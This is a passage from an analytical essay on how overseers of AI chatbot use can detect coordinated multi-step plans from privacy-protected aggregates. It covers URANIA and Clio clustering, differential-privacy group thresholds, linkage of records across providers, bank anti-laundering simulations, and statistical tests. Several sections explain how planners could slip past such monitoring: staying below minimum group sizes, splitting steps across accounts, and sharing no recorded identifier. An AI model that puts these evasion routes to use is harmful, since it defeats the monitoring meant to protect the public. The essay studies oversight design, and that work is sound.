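URANIA lost 92 per cent of the topics at the "high privacy" setting, even though that setting's total epsilon of 5 is far looser than most of the values considered so far. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four private settings to about 300 at the strictest. With a smaller epsilon, the clustering algorithm finds fewer usable centres and places many of them so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them.

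When the privacy setting rose from "very low" to "low", URANIA lost 11 per cent of its clusters but 36 per cent of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though their evaluation couldn't show which. Conversations about rare topics seem most likely to be excluded.

Other measures barely reflected the loss. The average similarity between each URANIA summary and the nearest Simple-Clio summary stayed around 0.75 and was highest, at 0.774, in the strictest setting. This measure covers only surviving summaries, so a missing topic doesn't lower it. Language model judges preferred URANIA's summaries in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but when a judge scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

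Liu and colleagues did a small privacy test with 100 made-up conversations, one of them about a sensitive health matter. They ran each system 200 times, half with the sensitive conversation included, and tried to tell the two kinds of run apart by checking how closely any summary resembled that conversation. They measured success by AUC, the probability that this check ranks a run with the conversation above a run without it, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.53 for URANIA and 0.58 for Simple-Clio.

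*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), a post on Google's research site, presents this as evidence of "significantly stronger protection". The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The test used an epsilon of 21. At that value, the formal guarantee allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than a billion. The post gives no epsilon values. It also describes epsilon as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", but the proof covers one conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

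Google was still presenting URANIA in June 2026. That month, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) announced a talk that would include the system's limitations and operational challenges. The announcement does not claim that Google uses the system routinely.

### How large a group must be to appear

DP itself can require minimum group sizes. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss et al., 2022) gives the example of an engineer who counts users by device model. If only one person owns a certain model, its presence in the list reveals that this person is in the data, however noisy the count beside it. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the list of models in advance and publishing a noisy count for every one, including those with no users. Topics that emerge from free text can't be listed in advance, so a system has to decide which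 groups to reveal, a task known as partition selection.

The usual method adds Laplace noise to the number of accounts in each group and publishes only the groups whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. A group with a single account vanishes when that account leaves, so DP allows it to appear with probability $\delta$ at most. Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ exceeds a positive number $t$ with probability $\frac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon t}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$, solving for $t$ and adding 1 for the account itself gives the threshold

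$$1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

*Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version for accounts that belong to several groups. With $\delta = 0.00001$ and one group per account, the threshold is about 12 accounts at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 109 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

A cleverer method can do somewhat better. Desfontaines and colleagues worked out the highest probability with which any DP method can reveal a group of $n$ accounts. An empty group must never appear. Each additional account can multiply the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ and add at most $\delta$, so after $n$ accounts it is at most

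$$\delta\,\frac{e^{n\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

This formula applies to small groups. For larger groups, a second limit applies because DP also restricts how quickly the probability of withholding a group can fall. The table applies both methods to a group of ten accounts, with $\delta = 0.00001$.

| Epsilon | Laplace threshold, in accounts | Chance that ten accounts appear, Laplace method | Chance that ten accounts appear, best possible method | Smallest group with at least an even chance, best possible method |
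|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109 | 0.0025% | 0.016% | 86 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 0.09% | 0.23% | 21 |
| 1 | 12 | 8% | 13% | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |

These odds are much worse than noise alone would suggest. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one noisy count chosen in advance can expose ten accounts almost every time if the overseer tolerates rare false alarms, but partition selection reveals them at most 13 per cent of the time. This is because partition selection must never list a group that doesn't exist, so its false-alarm rate is zero. Multiplying zero by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ still gives zero, so the chance of revealing a small group must come entirely from delta.

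An overseer who already suspects a particular combination of steps can ask for its noisy count and accept an occasional false alarm. Finding an unforeseen plan in a list of topics requires either a larger group or a weaker privacy guarantee.

The threshold rises further when accounts belong to several groups, because the system has to protect all their memberships together. URANIA's method for choosing keywords divides both epsilon and delta by the number of items each conversation may contribute. The same division for accounts in three groups would raise the Laplace threshold at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 12 to about 37. Gopi and colleagues partly compensate by letting accounts shift their weight from groups well above the threshold to groups still below it. But each account can add at most 1 to a group, so ten accounts can add at most 10, far short of 109.

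Researchers are still improving these methods. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) prove in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* that under some privacy settings, no single method is best when accounts can belong to more than one group. They also find that a system can reveal more groups if it doesn't have to publish their sizes. Better methods help mainly with groups near the threshold. The limit that Desfontaines and colleagues found applies to each group separately, so no method with the same epsilon and delta can give a group of ten accounts better odds of being revealed than those in the table's "best possible" column.

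A fixed minimum without noise, like Clio's, removes every group below it and no group that reaches it. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* shows that such a rule can protect people well if the expected count is below the minimum and outsiders know little about who is in the group. Every member an attacker already knows or controls effectively lowers the minimum by one. If the minimum is 20 accounts, an attacker could open 19, use them all to discuss a rare topic and learn from the cluster's appearance that someone else had discussed it too. Planners who know the minimum can keep their group below it.

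Whether a group passes also depends on what the minimum counts. URANIA counts conversations, so ten accounts with twenty conversations each on one topic would count as 200 and could easily pass. Clio sets separate minimums for accounts and conversations, so the same group could have too few accounts to pass.

### When no small cluster exists

A minimum group size can withhold a plan only if the plan forms its own group, and topic clustering often prevents this. Clio and URANIA both embed each conversation separately, so nothing else the account has done affects which cluster a conversation joins. A plan's supplier enquiries, freight bookings and requests for payment pages therefore go into separate clusters, each with other conversations on the same topic.

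Suppose each of the three steps in the example has its own cluster of 10,000 conversations, one from each account that performed it. The ten planners contribute 0.1 per cent of each cluster. They never form a cluster of their own, so the minimum size removes nothing. All three clusters exceed any plausible minimum and appear in the results with accurate titles and correct totals.

A plan spread across several large clusters is harder to recover than a small cluster that was suppressed. If ten accounts make the same strange request, they may form a small cluster that Clio normally discards, but Anthropic's safety staff can see it by running Clio without the minimum group size. Removing the minimum doesn't help if the accounts instead divide a plan into three ordinary steps, because the steps still fall into the same three large clusters.

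The cluster descriptions are unlikely to reveal the planners. If the model that writes them reads 50 of the 10,000 conversations in a cluster, there is only a 5 per cent chance that it sees any of the planners' requests, and its task is to describe what the conversations have in common. Averages hide the planners too. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed, then compared the average scores of clusters. If all ten of the planners' conversations in a cluster scored 5 and the other 9,990 scored 1, the average would be 1.004. But the planners' requests in the example look ordinary, so they would probably score 1 as well.

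Smaller clusters would only partly solve this problem. Suppose the provider splits the 10,000 freight bookings into 100 clusters of 100. If the planners' bookings are no more alike than anyone else's, there is a 63 per cent chance that all ten land in different clusters. If the planners all ship the same unusual goods, their bookings may land together and make up a tenth of one cluster. That would be easier to notice, but the cluster would still cover only the freight step. If the provider makes the clusters even smaller, more of them fall below the minimum size and disappear from the results.

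Clustering by something other than topic can regroup the requests from some coordinated plans. Clio lets analysts choose the facet, and Tamkin and colleagues give the user's prompting style as one example. If one piece of software wrote all thirty of the planners' requests in the same unusual style, those requests could form a cluster even though their topics differ. Requests written like everyone else's would not form such a cluster. The cluster would contain thirty conversations from ten accounts, so a minimum size might hide it from an ordinary analyst, but a safety run could show it.

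Staff can also narrow the data before clustering. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio only on those. Some clusters led to further runs, limited manual review and account removals, mostly for ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules prohibit. Narrowing makes a small group a larger share of the data, but staff must know which subject to select. For the plan in the example, they would need a reason to examine supplier enquiries, freight bookings and payment pages together.

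## Why exact sector totals cannot show that steps belong together

Even if the provider adds no noise and withholds no groups, the three sector totals in the example are the same with or without the plan. Each total counts the accounts that performed one step, so the totals don't show whether some accounts performed all three, which is the sign of a plan.

### What the totals leave open

Let $N$ be the number of accounts, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three sector totals, and let $t$ be the number of accounts that performed all three steps. Each total includes all $t$ of those accounts, so $t$ can't be larger than the smallest total.

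For the lower limit, count the accounts that missed a step. $N-a$ accounts missed A's step, $N-b$ missed B's and $N-c$ missed C's. At most $3N-a-b-c$ accounts therefore missed anything, and the rest performed all three steps. Subtracting from $N$ leaves at least $a+b+c-2N$ accounts, so

$$\max(0,\; a+b+c-2N) \le t \le \min(a,b,c).$$

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. *Bin-CE*, a paper about medical trials that combine several outcomes into one, gives the bounds for two events. They limit how often two outcomes can occur in the same patient when researchers know only how often each occurs.

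In the example, $a+b+c$ is 30,000 and $2N$ is 2,000,000, so $t$ can be anything from 0, if 30,000 different accounts performed one step each, to 10,000, if the same 10,000 accounts performed all three. The value of $t$ is about 1 in the ordinary world and about 11 in the world with the plan, both close to the bottom of this range.

Totals narrow the range only when most accounts perform each step. If the three totals are equal, the lower limit stays at zero until each exceeds two thirds of all accounts. If 700,000 of one million accounts are active in each sector, at least 100,000 must have performed all three steps, but few business tasks are that common.

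An overseer could assume that the steps are independent and estimate $t$ as $abc/N^2$, which is 1, but the totals can't test that assumption.

More detailed totals help only a little. Suppose the provider also publishes how many accounts performed each pair of steps. By chance, about 100 accounts perform both A's and B's, and the other two pairs have similar counts. Even if all three pair counts are exactly 100, $t$ can be anything from 0 to 100. The plan would usually raise each pair count by about ten, which is about as much as the count varies by chance. A test on one pair with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would detect the plan less than 2 per cent of the time.

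The example assumes that the planners are included in the 10,000. If they were additional, each sector total would rise by ten, a tenth of its standard deviation of about 100. An overseer could eventually detect the rise by adding the three totals together and averaging them over many months, provided that the planners repeated their steps every month and ordinary use never changed. Even then, at a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the overseer would need about 26 years of data for a 50% chance of detecting it.

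### Counting the accounts that appear in all three

The three-step count from the discussion of noise is $t$. It is still an aggregate, since the overseer sees no names or histories, but the provider has to join the three lists by account to compute it.

An overseer can still detect the ten accounts from this linked count after privacy noise is added. At $\varepsilon = 1$, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. Raising the alarm when the noisy count exceeds 7.9 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and detects the accounts about 97 per cent of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the alarm level has to rise to about 63 to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the detection rate drops to the 0.27 per cent calculated earlier.

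The overseer has an even chance of detecting a plan of about seven accounts at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 62 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With a single sector total, the same chance requires about 310 extra accounts even without noise, so linking can matter more than epsilon.

The calculation depends on the combination being rare among ordinary users. Enquiring about supplies, booking freight and setting up a payment page could all be normal for a small importer. If about 200 importers used the same provider for all three each month, the linked count would be around 201 and would vary by about 14. Ten planners would add less than this variation, and the overseer would detect them less than 1 per cent of the time, even with an exact count. The overseer needs to know how often innocent accounts combine the steps, which only past linked counts can show.

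### Linking first or adding noise first

Suppose each sector belongs to a different provider. The three providers use the same account identifiers, but each insists on adding noise before it shares anything. Noisy totals would be useless, because even exact totals don't show the overlap. The providers could instead share noisy lists.

For every account, each provider reports whether that account performed its step, but has a 27 per cent chance of reporting the opposite. The true answer is then 2.7 times as likely as the false one, which satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 1$ for that entry. Provider A's list would mark about 274,000 accounts as having performed the step, but only 7,300 of them would have done so.

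The overseer knows the error rate and can correct for it on average. But the corrected estimate of the three-way count has a standard deviation of about 900, compared with 1.4 when someone links the records before adding noise. The noisy lists also protect users less, since an account has an epsilon of 1 on each list and 3 in total. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each entry, the standard deviation is about a million, as large as the number of accounts.

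Cryptographers have studied this gap for two data holders. *Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (2025) considers two parties who each hold a list of $n$ yes/no entries and want to count the positions where both have a yes. If one or both randomise their entries, the error grows with $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 for a million accounts. This is essentially the best rate two parties can achieve under ordinary DP. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) compares this with a single server that holds both lists, whose error is only about $1/\varepsilon$ regardless of their length.

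*Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the same gap for the number of positions at which two lists differ. That number is the sum of the two totals minus twice the overlap, so anyone who knows the totals can calculate the overlap from the number of differences, or the reverse. The gap disappears if the parties use secure computation to calculate a joint result without showing each other their records, and add noise only to that result.

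The $\sqrt{n}$ limit describes the hardest lists, and the error can be smaller for sparse ones. If provider A randomises its list and provider B compares the result with its own true list of 10,000 accounts, the error for that pair of sectors falls sharply, to about 96. That is still much larger than the ten accounts the plan adds to the overlap.

### Searching fifty sectors

So far the overseer has known which three sectors to check. Suppose instead that the plan could involve any three of 50 sectors, each used independently by 1 per cent of accounts in a month. There are 19,600 possible triples.

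With exact linked counts, the search is still manageable. If the overseer raises an alarm whenever ten or more accounts share the same triple of sectors, coincidence will trigger it in about one ordinary month in 460, and the plan will always trigger it. The planners stand out only because ten accounts share a triple. Flagging individual accounts that use three or more sectors would work much worse, because about 13,800 accounts do so by chance and the ten planners would be hard to find among them.

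Differential privacy makes the search much harder. An account active in ten sectors belongs to 120 triples of sectors, so removing it can change 120 published counts. To protect a whole account at $\varepsilon = 1$, the Laplace noise on every count has to be 120 times as large as it would be if the account affected only one count. The provider can reduce the noise by capping the number of sectors it counts for each account and dropping the rest at random. The table shows the effect of the cap on an account that uses ten sectors, three of them for the plan.

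| Most sectors counted per account | Triples one account can affect | Standard deviation of the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Chance that all three plan steps survive the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 8% |
| 10 | 120 | 170 | 100% |
| 50 (no cap) | 19,600 | 28,000 | 100% |

A low cap removes most of the plan if the planners also use their accounts for other work, while a high cap adds enough noise to hide it. Noise from a normal distribution grows more slowly, by a factor of about 11 instead of 120 when the cap is ten. With $\mu = 1$, its standard deviation would be about 11, which is still more than the ten accounts add. This $\mu$ is a different privacy measure, and $\mu = 1$ doesn't translate directly into $\varepsilon = 1$.

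If planners use only three sectors, a cap of three drops none of their activity, and the noise on each count is as small as it was for the single linked count. The overseer would probably still miss them, because keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 0.001 across 19,600 noisy counts means raising the alarm level from 7.9 to about 18. Ten accounts would then trigger the alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the overseer knew which three sectors to check.

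The provider can give the overseer a lead with less privacy loss by adding noise to all the counts internally and releasing only the name of the triple with the largest noisy count. Adding an account can only raise counts, and none by more than one, so noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ is enough however many triples the account belongs to. This method names the plan's triple about 41 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$, but only about once in 7,000 attempts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It also names a triple in every ordinary month, so the name alone doesn't show that a plan exists. To check, the overseer would have to ask for a new noisy count of that triple, which uses more epsilon.

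### When every step has its own account

None of these tests works if the planners use a different account for each of the thirty steps. Joining records by account then doesn't link any of the steps, even if the provider holds complete records for every sector.

The overseer would need another value that the related records share, such as a payment card, a device or a delivery address. With 10,000 accounts in each of the three sectors, there are a trillion possible combinations of one account from each. A shared value narrows these down further when it can take more different values. Suppose the thirty accounts work in ten groups of three, and each group uses its own delivery location. If there are a million equally common locations, only about one combination will match by coincidence, as with the account identifiers. If there are 10,000, about 10,000 combinations will match by coincidence,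 and the plan's ten will be hard to find among them.

A less precise value can be enough to connect the steps if the whole plan shares it. With 10,000 locations, each has an average of one account per sector. If all thirty planners used the same location, the overseer would find at least ten accounts there in every sector, which would practically never happen by chance. But if the planners share no recorded value, the overseer can't connect their steps even with exact records from every provider.

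### Project Aurora: what separate banks miss

Banks already face a version of this problem because money launderers move funds through accounts at several banks, and each bank sees only the transfers that involve its own customers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has run two simulations to test how much combining data across banks helps detect laundering.

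BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. BIS added two kinds of laundering to the data. In complex layering, money spreads through a widening network of accounts and then comes together again. In smurfing, launderers split cash into amounts below banks' reporting threshold. BIS compared three views of the same payments: each institution's own data, the combined data within one country, and the combined data from all six countries.

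Institutions using fixed rules on only their own data found at most 25 per cent of the launderers. A graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between accounts, found about 80 per cent when it had data on payments across all six countries. Both the method and the data changed, and the better method explains much of the improvement, because machine learning models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules, apparently even when the data was kept separate.

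The comparison is clearer for false alarms. Machine learning raised about 40 per cent fewer than the fixed rules when it used separate data, and about 75 per cent fewer when it used national data. For every 100 false alarms under the rules, that leaves about 60 with separate data and about 25 with national data. Joining the data within each country therefore removed more than half of the false alarms that remained after the switch to machine learning.

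BIS also tested four ways for institutions to collaborate while protecting privacy. When institutions pooled records, they first encrypted account identifiers and added noise to other transaction data. When they trained a shared model, each participant kept its records and shared only model updates.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms compared with separate rules |
|---|---|---|
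| Each institution alone, fixed rules | up to 25% | none |
| Records pooled within each country | about 60% | similar to the 80% for cross-border pooling |
| Shared model, no pooled records | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| National pools and a shared model | 70% | over 75% |
| Records pooled across countries | about 75% | 80% |

BIS describes the gain as threefold, but that figure compares the last row with the first, so it again combines the effects of better models and wider data. Privacy protection lowered detection only slightly in the cross-border pool, from about 80 to about 75 per cent. A likely reason is that the noise changed the transaction data but left the links between accounts intact. In the earlier example of noisy lists, by contrast, the noise is added to the entries that have to match.

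The shared model without pooled records found more launderers than the national pools did, which is the main evidence against the need for linkage. Institutions could learn what laundering looks like elsewhere and then recognise it among their own customers. But BIS warns that this arrangement may miss the connections between launderers. It can help name participants without showing what they did together. It also relies on each launderer's account looking unusual, for example because money leaves it as soon as it arrives. The planners' accounts have no similar pattern for a local model to learn.

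### Project Hertha: a smaller gain

*Project Hertha*, published in June 2025 by the London branch of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives a fairer estimate of what a wider view adds. It simulated a year of payments in a country modelled on the United Kingdom, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. The simulation included 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. About 1 per cent of accounts and 0.04 per cent of transactions were illicit.

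Banks saw everything about their own customers, including payments by other methods. The payment system's operator saw every bank's payments within that system, but only the time, amount, purpose and pseudonymous identifiers of sender and receiver. When they worked together, the operator gave the banks a risk score for each account, and the banks' models learned when to rely on it. The banks never received each other's records.

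All three arrangements used the same kind of machine learning model and flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of accounts. The table shows the share of illicit accounts each one found. "New" schemes are three types that BIS left out of the models' training.

| Schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
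| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The wider view raised detection by five percentage points, or about 12 per cent, which BIS calls a "material, but small improvement". This figure measures the value of the added view better than Aurora's threefold gain does, because the method stays the same. But it doesn't measure the full value of linkage, since banks received scores instead of joined records.

The payment system alone did worse than the banks did, although it covered all of them, because a few details about everyone's payments were less useful than a full picture of each bank's own customers. Combining the two helped most with schemes that passed money through many accounts at several banks, doubling the accuracy for some of them. It helped least when a scheme involved few accounts or relied partly on cash and other payments outside the system.

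Past examples mattered far more for detection than the wider view. The payment system's models found 39 per cent of illicit accounts when trained on confirmed cases. Models that looked only for unusual patterns found 6 per cent, and more than 90 per cent of the accounts they flagged were innocent. Training on the known types of scheme raised detection even of the new types, from 5 to 31 per cent.

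Both projects used synthetic data, so their percentages are not forecasts for real banks. In Aurora, every institution recorded the same fields, nothing was missing and no scheme lasted longer than 14 days. Hertha used more realistic payment histories, but it left out business accounts, and its schemes came from experts' descriptions of known laundering. The designers decided how the criminals would be connected and then tested whether models could find those connections, but real criminals might leave fewer connections to find. BIS's *Project Aurora* web page, last updated in July 2025, lists real-world trials among the aims of a second phase.

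### How far payments resemble AI use

The comparison holds for how the data is divided, since a bank that sees one transfer in a laundering chain is in much the same position as an AI provider that sees one step of a plan. Both projects suggest that a wider view helps most when activity is spread over many accounts and institutions. Hertha also shows that the wider view can work without names, as long as each account keeps the same pseudonym throughout.

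Payments are easier to connect than AI requests, however. Every transfer record names a sender and a receiver, so an investigator can follow money from one account to the next, often across banks. A request to one AI provider leaves no trace in another provider's records. If a planner copies a supplier's name from one chatbot into another, the link between the two steps exists only on the planner's own computer. Agents that message each other through one provider's system are closer to the banking case, because the messages record who contacted whom.

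AI providers also have fewer past cases to learn from. Hertha's supervised models trained on many labelled examples of laundering, including schemes similar to those in the test. Confirmed AI plans made up of ordinary steps in several sectors are much scarcer, so an overseer's situation is closer to that of the models that found 6 per cent.

The planners in the example are also far rarer than Hertha's launderers, holding ten accounts in a million rather than one in every hundred. A detector that performed as well as Hertha's best arrangement and used the same threshold would flag about five of the ten planners and roughly 5,000 innocent accounts.

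## What can still be found from totals and unlinked records

The plan in the example changes no sector total, so no test on those totals can find it. Other coordinated activity does change a total, most simply by causing a surge. A one-month surge has to reach about 310 extra freight bookings, as calculated earlier, before an overseer has an even chance of noticing it. A longer surge can be noticed with fewer extra bookings per month. If 100 extra accounts book freight every month, the ten-month average rises by about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives the overseer a slightly better than even chance of noticing the surge at a false-alarm rate of 0.001. This assumes that ordinary demand stays level and that the overseer knows the level.

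A campaign can also change an outcome while the number of participants stays the same, such as when fake reviewers raise a product's ratings. A large group of accounts that behave alike can stand out in unlinked records even if they share no identifier.

### Counting outliers instead of naming them

At a small epsilon, a differentially private test can't reliably tell whether one particular record is anomalous. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2015) instead counts the anomalous records. It defines a record as an outlier if fewer than $k$ other records lie within a set distance of it. A sudden rise in the number of outliers could alert an overseer without identifying anyone.

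This count needs more noise than an ordinary one. Adding a record to a simple total raises it by one, but adding a record here can also change whether its neighbours are outliers. Suppose $k$ is 3 and several records have two neighbours each. A new record close to all of them gives each a third neighbour, so they all stop being outliers. When records have two attributes, a change to one record can move the count by up to $5k+1$, or 16 in this case. With seven attributes, the worst case is at least 43.

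Okada and colleagues avoid most of this noise by adjusting its level to the dataset. They work out how far one change could move the count in the actual data and in similar datasets, and give less weight to datasets that differ in more records. The noise level changes only gradually from one dataset to the next, so it reveals little about any single record. They tested the method on two sets of 50 records, each with five outliers. The noise was 10 to 30 times smaller than the worst case would require, and at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ or more its standard deviation was below 7.

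Okada and colleagues call the result "sufficiently practical", but the noise has a standard deviation near 7, and the data contain only five outliers. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would detect five new outliers less than 1 per cent of the time. The experiments also used a delta of 0.01, a thousand times the value in the earlier table on group sizes. Larger groups of outliers would be easier to detect, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of records, and they leave a faster algorithm for large datasets to future work.

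A second query helps locate outliers by returning the attributes, or combinations of attributes, that contain the most of them. It uses less epsilon because it doesn't publish the counts. It works poorly when no attribute has clearly more outliers than the others.

Outlier counts are poorly suited to detecting coordination because coordinated accounts resemble one another, whereas outliers are isolated. If the ten planners' accounts have nearly identical histories, each has nine close neighbours, so none of them is an outlier with $k = 3$.

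### Higher criticism

Another approach is to look for many slightly unusual accounts rather than a few very unusual ones. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average, so the 11 results are not evidence of real effects. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is higher than chance would explain, which he called "higher criticism".

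Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the test from the 5 per cent level to a whole range of levels. Suppose an overseer has a p-value for each of $N$ accounts, meaning the probability that an ordinary account would look at least as unusual. In ordinary data, a share of about $\alpha$ of the p-values falls below any level $\alpha$. Higher criticism measures the excess over that share, divides it by its standard deviation and takes the largest value over all levels up to some limit $\alpha_0$, often one half:

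$$HC = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \sqrt{N}\;\frac{(\text{share of p-values below } \alpha)-\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

The result is one number for the whole population. A provider could calculate it from unlinked records and tell the overseer only whether it was high, without listing any accounts. But the number has no formal privacy guarantee, and a single very small p-value can dominate it. Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below $1/N$, though for statistical accuracy rather than privacy.

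In one simulation, a million accounts have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except for 1,000 accounts whose scores are about 2.04 higher on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, a test on the average of all the scores would detect this group about 15 per cent of the time, and a test on the single highest score would detect it about 4 per cent of the time.

The group is easiest to detect at about twice the shift, which here means scores above 4.07. Ordinary accounts produce about 23 such scores, and the group adds about 21. An overseer who knew to count them would notice the group about 70 per cent of the time. Higher criticism has to search for the right level, so it needs a stricter alarm. This level alone would trigger that alarm about 30 per cent of the time, and other levels add to that chance. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference,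 Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, used a shift of 2 and no fixed false-alarm rate, and found that higher-criticism values with and without the group were well separated over 100 runs.

The overseer can notice the group without knowing who belongs to it. A list of the roughly 44 accounts that score above 4.07 would include about 23 innocent ones and leave out 979 of the 1,000 members. Statistical methods can limit the share of false entries in such a list, but Donoho and Jin point out that these methods yield very few discoveries when the signals are both rare and weak.

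### The detection boundary

How strong does each member's signal have to be? Donoho and Jin write the size of the group as $N^{1-\beta}$ and the shift in each member's score as $\sqrt{2r\ln N}$. A larger $\beta$ means a rarer group, and a larger $r$ means a stronger signal. Detection becomes possible when $r$ exceeds

$$\rho(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

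Above this boundary, higher criticism makes almost no errors once $N$ is large enough, even if the overseer doesn't know the group's size or strength. Below it, every test fails, including one designed with full knowledge of both. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends these results far beyond bell-shaped scores.

Identifying the members requires a stronger signal, with $r$ above $\beta$. The table shows both limits for a million accounts, with shifts measured in standard deviations of an ordinary account's score.

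| Accounts in the group | Shift needed to notice the group | Shift needed to list mostly members |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

These are theoretical limits, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary the test may need enormous samples. For a group of ten, the gap between noticing the group and naming its members is much smaller than the table suggests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, a test on the highest score needs each member's shift to be about 4.5 to have an even chance of noticing ten accounts among a million. A list of all accounts above 4.5 would then contain about five members and three or four other accounts, so an overseer who could notice the group could also nearly name it.

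In the example, each step is ordinary, so the planners' scores on the separate steps have no shift and higher criticism finds nothing. A score for the combination of steps could have a large shift, but calculating it requires all three steps to be in one account's history.

Higher criticism also works on totals. Donoho and Jin describe how Neill and Lingwall used it to look for disease outbreaks by comparing each area's latest case count with its own history, then checking whether too many areas were unusually high at once. An overseer could do the same with clusters of conversations. Suppose a provider publishes weekly counts for 800 clusters. If nothing unusual is happening, each cluster has a 1 in 53 chance of exceeding every count from the previous 52 weeks, so about 15 clusters do so in an ordinary week. If the clusters varied independently, 30 or more would do so in only about one week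 in 2,000. An overseer could therefore detect a campaign that pushed many clusters slightly above their usual levels, even if no single cluster looked alarming.

But clusters don't vary independently. A holiday or a news story can raise dozens of them in the same week, and Donoho and Jin note that the standard test can perform badly when results are strongly correlated. They describe a version that corrects for correlations, but using it requires knowing the correlations or estimating them accurately.

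### From a distorted outcome to the accounts behind it

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, preprint, September 2026) describes a method that starts with totals and uses accounts only afterwards, with online reviews as the example. The first stage receives a histogram of one product's star ratings over one period, the number of ratings, and a reference histogram from the product's past. It receives no account names or information about individual reviews.

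The first stage uses the Wasserstein-1 distance to measure how far the new histogram is from the reference. This distance is the smallest average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. Even honest ratings never match the reference exactly, so the method subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce. A positive result means that the ratings differ from the reference more than expected by chance.

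Only after these results are final does the second stage open the logs of who took part. If $d_t$ is the result for period $t$ and $a_{u,t}$ is the number of actions account $u$ took in that period, the account's score is

$$S_u=\sum_t a_{u,t}\,d_t.$$

An account gets a high score by repeatedly taking part in distorted periods. Activity alone isn't enough, because negative results in other periods reduce the score. The fixed order also keeps investigators from deciding that a period is suspicious because of who took part in it.

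For the main test, Guo and colleagues simulated manipulation in real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each of the 30 runs sampled 2,000 products, each with at least 300 reviews. The first 120 reviews of each product formed the reference. In a later block of 30 reviews, the researchers changed six ratings below five stars to five stars and assigned them to invented accounts. They then varied how many of these ratings came from each invented account, while keeping the ratings the same.

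The table shows how well two scores separated the invented accounts from real reviewers of the same products. As in URANIA's privacy test, the ranking measure is ROC-AUC, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Manipulated ratings per account | ROC-AUC, score from distorted histograms | ROC-AUC, simple count of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
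| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

The histograms are the same in every row, so an overseer would have equally good evidence of manipulation each time. The overseer could trace that evidence to the accounts only when the campaign used them repeatedly. Simply counting reviews did much better (last column), so the rise to 0.797 doesn't prove the method's value. Few real reviewers appeared more than once in the sampled blocks, and Guo and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because it doesn't control for activity.

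A second experiment removed this difference. Each invented account supplied eight ratings and had a twin with the same number of reviews, for the same products at the same times, but with the original ratings. Counting reviews couldn't distinguish the accounts from their twins, while the histogram score reached 0.744. When the researchers changed ratings without changing any block's average, the histogram score reached 0.909, and a different distance measure reached 0.967. A histogram can therefore expose manipulation that leaves the average rating unchanged.

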